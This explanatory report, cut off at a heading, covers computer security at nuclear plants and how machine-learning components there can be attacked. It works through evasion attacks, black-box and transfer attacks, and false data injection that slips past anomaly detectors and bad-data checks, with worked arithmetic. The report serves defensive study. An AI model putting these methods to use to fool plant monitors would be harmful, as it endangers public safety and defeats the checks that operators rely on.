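# How AI-specific security threats at nuclear facilities differ from traditional cybersecurity risks

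## How are computers at nuclear facilities protected, and what is a machine-learning component?

Nuclear facilities include power plants, research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and stores for spent fuel. Computers measure, display and control much of what happens inside them, and computer security at these sites means stopping people from misusing those computers or the information on them. For most of its history, it has mainly dealt with intruders who get into a machine through faulty software, a stolen password or an infected device. The industry is now also exploring artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in the form of machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by an engineer. An attacker can make such a program give wrong answers without touching its code. How much difference this makes to security depends on what the existing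 protection already does.

### Safety, security and two kinds of computing

Nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as a seized pump, a cracked pipe or an operator misreading a gauge, while nuclear security deals with people who want to steal nuclear material or sabotage the plant. A safety engineer can look up how often valves of a certain type have stuck, and can expect that two independent valves will seldom stick on the same day. That expectation doesn't hold against a saboteur, who can target both valves at once. Safety and security sometimes conflict, as with a door that staff must be able to open in a fire but guards would like to keep locked.

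A plant also has two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office and business work, such as e-mail, payroll and document storage. Operational technology (OT), such as the controller that sets a pump's speed, consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. An IT department can usually install a security update overnight and restart the machine, but an OT engineer may have to wait months for the next planned shutdown because the machine is running the pump. The engineer may then have to repeat a set of tests before anyone will rely on the machine again.

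Specialists describe what an attacker can damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission, and availability that a system works when someone needs it. Offices usually put confidentiality first. In OT the order tends to reverse, since a stolen temperature reading does little harm while a false or missing one can lead an operator to do the wrong thing. (There are exceptions. The layout of an alarm system is worth keeping secret wherever it is stored.)

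The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, bases its definition of a cyberattack on the same three properties. According to its *Computer Security in the Nuclear World* (2023), the attacker works "through unauthorized access to (or actions within) a susceptible computer-based system". The words in brackets extend the definition to insiders who are authorised to log on.

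### The American rule and its guides

The central requirement in the United States is 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 2009. Under it, each company licensed to run a nuclear power plant must protect the computers and networks tied to safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support system whose compromise would harm those functions. The protection must hold against attacks up to the "design basis threat", the official description of the adversary a plant must be able to defeat.

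The rule sets the goal and leaves the method to the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes one acceptable method in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC first published the guide in 2010 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* and published a revision on 3 February 2023 (Gavrilas, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*). The guide contains a template for a plant's security plan and a catalogue of individual protective measures, called security controls. The NRC adapted these controls to reactors from general federal standards for computer security and for industrial control systems. Some are technical, such as restrictions on who can log in, and others are operational and management controls, such as training and purchasing rules.

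The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counted 55 operating plants with 94 reactors. One plant wrote its cybersecurity plan from Regulatory Guide 5.71, and the other 54 used an NRC-accepted template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association. The two documents are similar in that both list 147 controls and are meant to meet the same rule.

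Elsewhere, national regulators write their own requirements, and many draw on the IAEA's advisory guidance. The terms vary, but the sequence of work is much the same.

### Protection step by step

To decide which computers to protect, a nuclear plant first identifies what it must be able to do to stay safe, keep intruders out and respond to an emergency. It then identifies the systems that perform those functions and the computers within them. Daniel Warner of the NRC's cybersecurity branch gave working definitions to the agency's reactor safety advisers in a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Joint Plant Operations, Radiation Protection & Fire Protection and Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2023). A critical system performs, or is associated with, a safety, security or emergency function. A critical digital asset is a digital device or network that is part of a critical system or supports one,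 and whose failure or compromise would harm such a function.

If a pump cools safety equipment, the pump system is critical and its digital speed controller is a critical digital asset. The laptop that a technician plugs into the controller to calibrate it is also a critical digital asset. In 2012 the NRC took exception to an industry guide whose wording could have excluded such test and maintenance equipment. Tracing these links takes several kinds of knowledge, and the NRC's draft revised guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), puts computer specialists, plant engineers and physical security staff on one team. The team also walks the site to check that the equipment there matches the records.

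José March-Leuba, one of the advisers, doubted that lists of assets were enough. He cited a casino that thieves had attacked through the computerised thermometer in its aquarium, a device that no list of critical assets would have contained. Warner replied that the programme protects the pathways an attacker could take as well as the listed devices, and that it uses layers of defence with weaknesses in different places. The reply is reasonable, but a list still depends on the analysis behind it, which could easily miss a model that someone trains on an office server.

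Nuclear plants protect each computer system according to the harm that compromising it could cause, which the IAEA calls the graded approach. Protecting everything to the highest standard would cost too much and make it hard to tell the important equipment from the trivial. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* places systems in zones and gives each zone the security level of its most demanding function. A single safety function therefore raises the level for all the routine equipment in its zone, so designers have a good reason to keep the two separate.

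American rules are moving further in this direction. *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.110) is a newer option for plants licensed under the NRC's framework for advanced reactors. The operator starts with two possible results of an attack, which are the loss of functions that prevent a release exposing the public to doses above set limits and the loss of the digital part of the plant's physical security. The operator then identifies the computers through which an attack could cause either result, and protects them in proportion to the consequences.

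**Separating the levels.** Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) describes a defensive architecture as a design feature that places systems in zones according to the importance of their functions. Regulatory Guide 5.71 offers a model with five levels. Level 0 is the public internet, levels 1 and 2 hold the company's and the site's business networks, and levels 3 and 4 belong to the plant, with safety and control systems at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 down to level 3 and from level 3 down to level 2, but not back up. (The IAEA numbers its levels the other way round, with 1 as the strictest, which causes some confusion when people from different countries compare drawings.)

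Plants enforce this one-way flow with a data diode, a hardware link with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, often joined by a single optical fibre. No return path exists, so a software fault or stolen password cannot open one. Coleman, who manages products for a company that sells these devices, argues that a diode would have stopped a ransomware attack that spread from a water utility's office network into its treatment controls, while still letting readings out. Coleman has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the lack of a return path is a physical property of the device. Charles Brown, another of the NRC's advisers, proposed starting the whole effort with a boundary around the control room and safety systems that has no way in and lets data leave only through hardware that nobody can compromise. He considered this more important than checking devices one by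 one.

A data diode does not check whether the readings that pass through it are correct. Because nothing can pass through it in the other direction, software updates and new settings have to reach the protected levels by another route.

**Controlling what people carry and buy.** The usual route into a protected system is a USB drive or laptop that someone carries in. Plants therefore restrict which drives staff may use, scan them on a separate machine first, and use maintenance laptops only for maintenance. Equipment can also arrive already compromised. The IAEA advises operators to include security requirements in their agreements with suppliers and to apply them throughout a system's development. Under NRC guidance for digital safety systems, the developer's working environment must keep out undocumented code.

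The remaining risk comes from insiders, the people who have permission to be there. The IAEA counts both those who knowingly help an attacker and those whom an attacker has tricked. Before American plants let anyone move around unescorted, they check the person's identity, criminal record and credit history and arrange a psychological assessment. Afterwards, they rely on supervisors and colleagues to notice odd behaviour. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would relax some of these measures, for instance by dropping repeat credit checks, which in the agency's experience add little.

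Some attacks will get through these defenses, so 10 CFR 73.54 requires a plant to detect attacks in time, limit the consequences, correct the weakness and restore the affected systems. In practice, this means logs, alarms on unusual network traffic, a response team that draws on operations and engineering as well as security, and clean copies of software for rebuilding systems.

NRC inspectors then check whether a plant does what its plan describes. They spend about a week on site, on a schedule of every two years from 2022 and every three years from 2026. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the first two rounds of inspections found hundreds of deficiencies across the fleet, although its auditors judged the inspection programme fundamentally sound. No plant has ever notified the NRC of a cyber event under the rule written for that purpose. The NRC explains that plants have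 used the general safety and security reporting channels instead, so the lack of notifications is weaker evidence than it seems that such events are rare.

The June proposal would also cut about 19 percent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, to put safety and security ahead of general computer hygiene. It would let applicants for new reactors of any type choose between the two rules. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the same presidential order.

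### Three incidents

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one Microsoft database server to the next, reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It entered the company's business network through a contractor's data line that bypassed the firewall, then spread to the plant network. Its traffic overloaded both networks. Operators lost the safety parameter display, which shows the most important reactor readings, for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down for other reasons and the analogue instruments still worked, so the outage caused no danger. The worm was not aimed at the plant, and it exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier.

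Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control network had no connection to the internet. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached the network on portable drives and exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. It was signed with genuine digital certificates stolen from two hardware firms, so computers accepted it as legitimate software. When it found the controllers it was designed to attack, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying earlier, normal readings to the operators. Outside analysts have put the number of centrifuges lost at around a thousand. After Stuxnet, it was hard to treat physical separation as sufficient protection, or to assume that operators' screens showed what the equipment was actually doing.

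In September 2019, the authorities learned that a computer at the Kudankulam nuclear plant in southern India was infected with Dtrack, malware that collects information and that security researchers link to the North Korean group Lazarus. The plant at first dismissed the reports, but the state operator then confirmed them. The operator said the infected machine was on the administrative network, which had internet access, and that the control systems, on a separate network, were unaffected. If that account is right, separating the networks kept the malware away from the control systems. The intruders may still have taken documents about the plant that would be useful to anyone planning a more serious attack.

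The three cases differ widely in motive and skill, but in each one an unauthorized program ran on a computer and left evidence: a flood of network traffic, altered controller code, or a file on a disk. Most of the controls described above are meant to keep such programs out or detect their traces. A machine-learning component, however, can go wrong even when no such program is present.

### What a machine-learning component is

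In ordinary plant software, an engineer writes the rules, such as a rule to sound an alarm if vibration exceeds seven millimetres per second. In a machine-learning component, a training program derives the rules from examples that engineers supply.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a pump will fail within the next month. It has two inputs: *v*, the vibration in millimetres per second, and *d*, how many degrees hotter than usual the bearing is.

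score = 0.6 × *v* + 0.3 × *d* − 3.3

chance of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line only converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The model consists of its architecture, which is the form of the two equations, and its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers 0.6, 0.3 and −3.3. A pump with a vibration of 2 and a bearing 1 degree warm gets a score of −1.8 and a 14 percent chance of failure. With a vibration of 5 and a bearing 6 degrees warm, the score is 1.5 and the chance is 82 percent. Running the model on new readings like this is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

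The value 0.6 was set by training rather than by a programmer. Engineers first collected training data, here the records of many past pumps, each with its readings and a label that tells whether the pump failed. The training program starts from arbitrary parameters, calculates an answer for a pump, compares it with the label and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose the pump at 82 percent did fail. The right answer was 1, so the model's answer was 0.18 too low. A common method multiplies that shortfall by each parameter's input and by a small step size, say 0.01, and adds the result to the parameter. The parameter 0.6, whose input is 5, grows by 0.01 × 0.18 × 5 and becomes 0.609. Likewise, 0.3 becomes 0.311, and −3.3, which has no input and is treated as multiplying 1, becomes −3.298. With these new parameters, the same readings give 83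 percent. The program repeats this over all the pumps, many thousands of times, until the answers stop improving.

An engineer who reviews this software will find two multiplications, a sum and an exponential, all of them correct whatever the parameters are. The information about failing pumps, and any mistake in it, came from the records and is stored in the parameters, not in the code.

A person can still follow the reasoning of a model with three parameters, but real models have thousands, and large language models have billions. Scott Purvis, who heads information management in the IAEA's nuclear security division, told Hewes in 2023, in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security*, that it is often hard to understand how such models reach their conclusions. He said this is a particular problem when a model replaces a sensor that measured something directly.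 Models have become far more capable since then, but their size still makes them hard to follow by hand.

Models also differ in their output. A predictive model returns a number or a category, as the pump model does. A generative model produces new text, images or computer code. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment, and it composes an answer by repeating that prediction. An agentic system gives a generative model access to tools. The model may search a database, read the result, choose a next step and carry it out, such as by sending a message or filling in a form. It may repeat this process many times before a person looks at the outcome.

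### Three running examples

The threats to a model depend on where its data come from and who acts on its output. Three hypothetical systems, each of a kind that the industry uses or is considering, cover most of these cases.

The **pump model** is a larger version of the one above. Sensors on the plant's pumps record vibration, temperature and electrical current, and the readings leave the protected levels through a data diode. The model runs on the business side, where a maintenance planner uses its estimates to decide which pump to open next. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) describes such predictive maintenance, for turbines, pumps and cooling systems, as one of the main attractions of AI for the industry. The model controls nothing, but if it rates a failing pump as healthy, the planner may leave that pump alone.

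The **anomaly detector** watches many plant signals at once. It has few or no labelled examples of attacks or breakdowns to learn from, so it learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the readings depart from it. The simplest version learns how one signal follows from another. If past data show a flow of 2 litres per second for every percent of pump speed, it expects 160 litres per second at 80 percent. A reading of 148 is off by 12, so the alarm sounds if the engineers have set the threshold at 8. Hewes describes the hope that such a detector might notice when attackers feed operators false data, as Stuxnet's makers did, because the readings do not quite fit together. A detector used this way is a security measure, so an attacker has a reason to defeat it first.

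The **document assistant** is a language model that helps engineers find information in procedures, manuals and maintenance records. When an engineer types a question, a search program picks out the passages that seem most relevant. The system combines the question and passages into a single text, and the model uses it to write an answer. The model's parameters may come from an outside company that trained it on text the plant's staff have never seen. At first the assistant only answers questions, but it becomes an agent if it is given permission to open a work order or e-mail a supplier.

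### AI as target and AI as tool

Case Lackner and Zarka distinguish between two things people call an "AI threat." The first is that AI systems inside a facility create new ways to attack it, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial inputs, designed to make a model answer wrongly. The second is that publicly available models help outsiders, including fairly unskilled ones, write malware, sift through open information about a plant, or compose convincing messages to its staff.

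A threat is specific to AI when it exploits something a model has learned or how the model handles its input, so a plant without a model does not have that weakness. Getting the pump model to pass a failing pump is such an attack, even if the attacker uses only simple tools such as a spreadsheet or a screwdriver. A criminal who has a language model write an e-mail to a plant engineer is attacking the engineer instead. AI may make such e-mails better and much more numerous, but the method is familiar to the engineer's employer and works even if the plant has no AI. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an attacker may use one model to look for weaknesses in another.

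## How can a component with no coding error be made to fail?

Suppose an attacker wants the pump model to rate a worn pump as healthy. The equations contain no programming mistake to exploit, so the attacker looks for readings that make them give a wrong answer. In a model with many inputs, such readings are often very close to the true ones.

### Flaws in code and flaws in what a model has learned

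Most computer security deals with flaws that can be traced to a specific place in the code. For example, a programmer reserves memory for 64 characters and forgets to check the input's length. An attacker sends 200 characters, and the extra ones overwrite adjacent memory. The program departs from its specification at one line, which the vendor can rewrite.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual routine for handling flaws in code. Each flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine can look up the flaw in that version, and the owner then installs a newer one. Machine-learning software fits this routine as long as the flaw is in the code. For example, a memory error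 in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, has a CVE number.

The learned part of a model has no line of code to rewrite. Nobody specifies what the pump model must output for a vibration of 4.1 and a bearing 3 degrees warmer than normal. Engineers have training records and a test, such as a required share of correct outputs on records kept out of training. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), an Idaho National Laboratory report on nuclear security, states the underlying assumption that the training data include everything the model will have to interpret in service. A good test result supports that assumption for typical inputs, but it is weak evidence about any particular combination of a hundred readings, and there are far too many combinations to test.

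An engineer also cannot correct wrong answers one at a time. Changing the 0.6 in the two-input pump model to fix one pump's rating changes the rating of every other vibrating pump.

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, tried to describe this weakness in one of its usual notices. The notice applies to any neural network trained by gradient descent, the method of small corrective steps used to train the pump model. A neural network is a model built from many small scoring formulas in layers, with each layer's results feeding the next. CERT/CC called the problem a "vulnerability in the algorithm". The notice lists no affected vendor or version, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. In the cases it knew of, attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

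CERT/CC also wrote that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. This claim is too strong without a limit on how much the adversary may change, as a small calculation shows.

### One hundred small changes

Suppose an alarm takes 100 sensor readings, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training records. Half of those records came from faults, so zero lies midway between the average normal and faulty readings. The alarm multiplies each reading by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and sounds if the total is above zero. A real fault produces a total of 0.4, so the alarm sounds.

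An attacker can shift every reading by 0.05 standard deviations, which is 0.1 degrees for a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The attacker lowers each reading that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the 100 shifts lower it by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, so the alarm does not sound.

Random errors of the same size have little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each reading goes up or down by 0.05, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. Random errors would silence the alarm only if at least 90 of the 100 shifts went in the direction an attacker would choose, which happens less than twice in a hundred million billion tries. An engineer who tested this alarm by adding noise to its readings would find it extremely reliable, but that result holds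 only for noise.

No set of shifts smaller than 0.04 can silence the alarm, because shifting every reading by *ε* can lower the score by at most 10*ε*. An attacker who controls only ten of the sensors has to shift each by 0.4, eight times as far as before, and someone might notice that.

By comparison, a fixed rule that sounds an alarm when one temperature exceeds 350 degrees is hard to fool discreetly. If the true reading is 358, the attacker has to subtract 8 degrees, and a second thermometer will show the gap. The two-input pump model is also hard to fool discreetly. To lower its output for the worn pump from 82 percent to 50 by equal shifts, an attacker must subtract about 1.7 from a vibration reading of 5 and 1.7 degrees from the reading for a bearing that is running 6 degrees warm.

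*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this arithmetic. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting every input by *ε* moves the score by *ε* × *m* × *n* if all the shifts push it the same way, but by roughly *ε* × *m* × √*n* if the shifts are random and the weights are of similar size. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can therefore move the score about √*n* times as far as random shifts would, which is 10 times as far for a hundred inputs and 100 times for ten thousand.

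They also tested a model that had learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and had the same mathematical form as the pump model. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the original images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction pushed the model toward the wrong answer, it misclassified 99 percent. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

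### The definition of an evasion attack

An evasion attack changes a model's live input so that the model gives a wrong output. The formal version uses the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as an answer gets worse:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the trained model with its parameters fixed, *x* is the true input, *y* is the right answer and *L* is the loss. The attacker chooses *δ*, the list of changes to the input. The second part limits their size to *ε*. In the toy alarm example, size meant the largest change to any single reading. Size can also be measured by the combined length of all the changes, or by the number of readings altered, which suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors.

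Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) point out in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* that this reverses training. An engineer trains a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on fixed data. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the data to raise the loss. Both can use the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity being adjusted. For the toy alarm, the gradient just gives the attacker the sign of each weight. For a large neural network, software computes the gradient automatically, with the same routine used to train the network.

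The definition does not require the attacker to alter a file or log on to a computer. CERT/CC cites a March 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. The IAEA's definition of a cyberattack, which depends on unauthorised access or actions, fits that case badly because the stickers were on the road and the car's computer processed the camera image as designed.

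### From spam filters to a government classification

The idea is older than modern AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classification of attacks on machine learning, traces early cases to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Those filters were linear, meaning they added up weighted evidence, much as the toy alarm does.

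In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that recognise images, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They reversed the problem and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network classified every one as "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see.

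One small network that read handwritten digits misread every training image after deliberate changes averaging 0.058 of the pixel range. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same images. A second team, led by Biggio, independently published a similar method in the same year.

The early method needed a slow search for each image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step that moves every input by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. This step is the best attack on the toy alarm but only approximates the best attack on a neural network, and later methods repeat it many times in smaller steps.

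NIST now classifies these attacks first by whether the system is predictive or generative, then by the stage of the model's life, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge. For predictive systems, the attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, or extract private information. These goals correspond closely to the three properties that conventional security protects. NIST lists evasion (NISTAML.022) as an integrity violation at the deployment stage, when the model is already in use, whereas data poisoning acts on the model during training.

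These identifiers resemble CVE numbers, but each labels a kind of attack and isn't tied to a product version or patch. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity classifications, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker on the toy alarm knew the sign of every weight. NIST calls this a white-box attack, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. For the pump model, the attacker could be an insider with copies of the parameter file and the maintenance records. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

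In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe the answers. If the answers come with a confidence, such as 82 percent, small trial changes show which way to go. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still feel along the boundary between one label and the next. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. (Many real cases fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.)

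A thousand queries is a small number for a public online service but a large one for the pump model, which rates pumps for one maintenance planner and does not need to accept outside queries. An attacker who cannot query a model may still be able to train a substitute on similar data, work out an attack on it and use that attack on the real model. An attack that also works on the real model is said to transfer.

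Adversarial inputs made for one model often fool others, but the success rate varies. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for one model on other models, which misclassified between 2 and 87 percent of them, depending on the pair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that a single fixed, barely visible pattern makes a network misclassify most natural photographs, and that the same pattern carries over to other networks.

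Chen and colleagues tested transfer on two tasks closer to a power plant's. The first was classifying voltage signals as normal or as one of three types of disturbance, which the classifier did with 97.5 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 67.5 percent when they worked out small changes on a substitute model and applied them to 40 percent of the points in each signal. The second task was forecasting energy use in a simulated office building. The average error rose from about 5 to 26 percent when the attack changed the temperature data by 0.35 percent and the occupancy data by 2.4 percent on average.

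However, the attacker in that study trained the substitute model on the target system's labelled records, which an outsider to a nuclear plant would not normally have. Keeping a model and its data secret therefore makes an attack harder and less certain to succeed, but doesn't remove the weakness.

### Why models have this weakness

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, and the answer affects whether retraining a model would help. Szegedy and colleagues described them as rare pockets scattered among the possible inputs, too small for random sampling to hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the dangerous regions are broad because designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In such networks, many small shifts add up as they do in the toy alarm.

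This would also explain why an adversarial input made for one model often fools another. Two models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so shifting an input in the same direction causes errors in both. In one comparison, when a neural network and a simple linear model both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time.

Later measurements count against the strict version of this account, which assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same straight stretch of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the function bent more along the attack direction than along random ones. The network therefore did not behave as one simple sum between the two images. The looser idea, that many small changes can push the output in the same direction, is still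 possible because a function can bend often and keep rising.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the right answer, including patterns that people never notice. A model that monitors a pump might learn to rely on a faint ripple in the motor current that accompanies bearing wear. No engineer would look for the ripple, and a tiny change to the signal would hide it.

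To test the idea, they altered images slightly so that a trained network misclassified each one, for example labelling a dog as a cat. They gave every image its false label, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person, and trained a new network on it. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could not have learned to do this from meaningless glitches, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like.

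Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there might be other causes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues questioned whether features that people can see are enough to make a model resistant. Training on images reduced mostly to such features helps much less than training directly against attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Under the same attack, the model trained on reduced images kept 2 percent accuracy, while the model trained against attacks kept 61.6 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to the brittle patterns returning during ordinary training.

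Crawford and colleagues also found a way to tell whether an attack uses patterns that every copy of a network learns or exploits a quirk of one copy. They trained four more copies of a network, identical except for the random starting parameters, and checked whether the adversarial images made for the original changed the copies' answers too. With a budget of 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40 percent of the successful attacks barely affected the copies, but at 8/255 that fell to 0.2 percent. So retraining from a new random start would stop many of the weakest attacks but very few of the stronger ones.

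A newer explanation is that networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so activating one feature slightly disturbs others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the disturbance small, but an attacker can combine many small disturbances into a large one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the arrangement of their features alone. The calculated attack pointed in almost the same direction as the attacks that an automatic search found. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and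 an image network that also suggest superposition makes networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as one sufficient cause among others, which seems right. It could also partly explain why the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are so easy to disturb.

### Ordinary software fails on odd inputs too

A sceptical engineer could object that none of this is new. Attackers have always sent programs inputs that the programmers did not expect, as with the 200 characters in a space for 64. Failure without a coding error also has a precedent in MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Programs that followed its specification exactly were still insecure, because attackers learned to make different files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues note that this weakness also received a CVE number.

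The objection is partly right, since a correct program can be insecure with or without machine learning, but the remedies differ. Programmers could replace MD5 with a better method that does the same job, while CERT/CC could name no such replacement for neural networks. The 200 characters break a rule that a program can check before it accepts them. In the toy alarm, every altered reading is an ordinary value, so a check for impossible readings lets all of them through. A tester can also confirm that a vendor's patch has removed a memory error, but after retraining can confirm only that the old adversarial inputs no longer work.

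Spring and colleagues also question the small budget *ε* itself. Access to a computer is usually all or nothing, so an attacker who can alter a file at all can alter it as much as they like, and has no obvious reason to stop at a twentieth of a standard deviation. Spring and colleagues suggest that researchers favour small budgets largely because they keep the mathematics manageable. Evidence from real attacks gives this view some support. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring the images.

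An attacker may have to keep the change to each reading small because an operator is watching the same readings on a trend display, or because a second instrument measures the same flow. Changes small enough to go unnoticed can still cause an error in a model that combines a hundred readings, even when they are too small to defeat a rule on a single temperature.

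## What happens when the plant data fed to a model are manipulated?

False data injection means feeding forged measurements to a control or monitoring system. It is older than machine learning and doesn't require it. Stuxnet, for example, replayed normal readings to the operators without involving a learned model. Such a model gives attackers a new target, but it can also help defenders, since some models are built to detect readings that are inconsistent with each other.

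### Forged readings without machine learning

The simple anomaly detector introduced earlier raised an alarm because a pump at 80 percent speed delivered 148 litres per second instead of 160. An attacker can prevent the alarm by changing only the speed reading, from 80 to 74 percent. The detector expects a flow of 148 at that speed, and both readings look ordinary. This attack does not depend on machine learning, since an engineer could have written the same detector by hand.

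Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out the general case. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it calculates the rest from its meters, a process called state estimation. In the simplified linear version:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* the meter readings, *e* the measurement errors, and *H* a table of numbers that describes how the grid is connected. The computer finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates *Hx̂*, the readings the meters should show if *x̂* is right. A large difference, *z* − *Hx̂*, suggests a bad meter.

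A forger can pick any false shift *c* and add *Hc* to the readings *z*. The estimate then moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, but the difference between the readings and the values the estimate predicts stays the same, because (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*. The control centre's check for bad meters therefore gives the same result as before, even though its picture of the grid is now false. Most of the entries in *Hc* can be zero, so the forger may need to alter only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, forging ten was usually enough to put a chosen false value into a chosen estimate.

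Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult. The attacker has to know *H*, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only inside the control centre, and has to tamper with meters that are often in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong.

### What a learned model changes

Attackers could therefore forge values within normal limits, alter only a few meters and produce a false computed picture before anyone used a learned model. In the grid attack, the false estimate follows correctly from the forged readings, and an engineer working from the same readings would reach it too. With a learned model, a small forgery can cause a large error, so the answer may not follow even from the readings the model received.

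The forger may also need less knowledge of the plant. Someone who can query the model, or a copy of it, can try forged values until one works, without writing down an equation like the one above. When a model calculates conditions at thousands of points that have no instruments, operators have no readings to compare with most of its output.

The terms "false data injection" and "evasion" overlap. Injection describes how false information enters a system, while evasion describes its effect on a model. Forging a vibration reading so that the pump model classifies a worn pump as healthy is both. The road stickers that misled a Tesla were only evasion, since the camera accurately recorded what was in front of it. Stuxnet's replayed readings were injection but not evasion, because they deceived people rather than a model.

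*Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) describes what such forgery might do at a nuclear plant. During an emergency, an attacker lowers the reported temperature or pressure in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The values look normal, so the operators delay emergency cooling. In another scenario, false high vibration readings from a turbine cause a needless and expensive shutdown. Both scenarios are plausible but hypothetical, so measurements have to come from laboratory studies.

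### Four models of one heat exchanger

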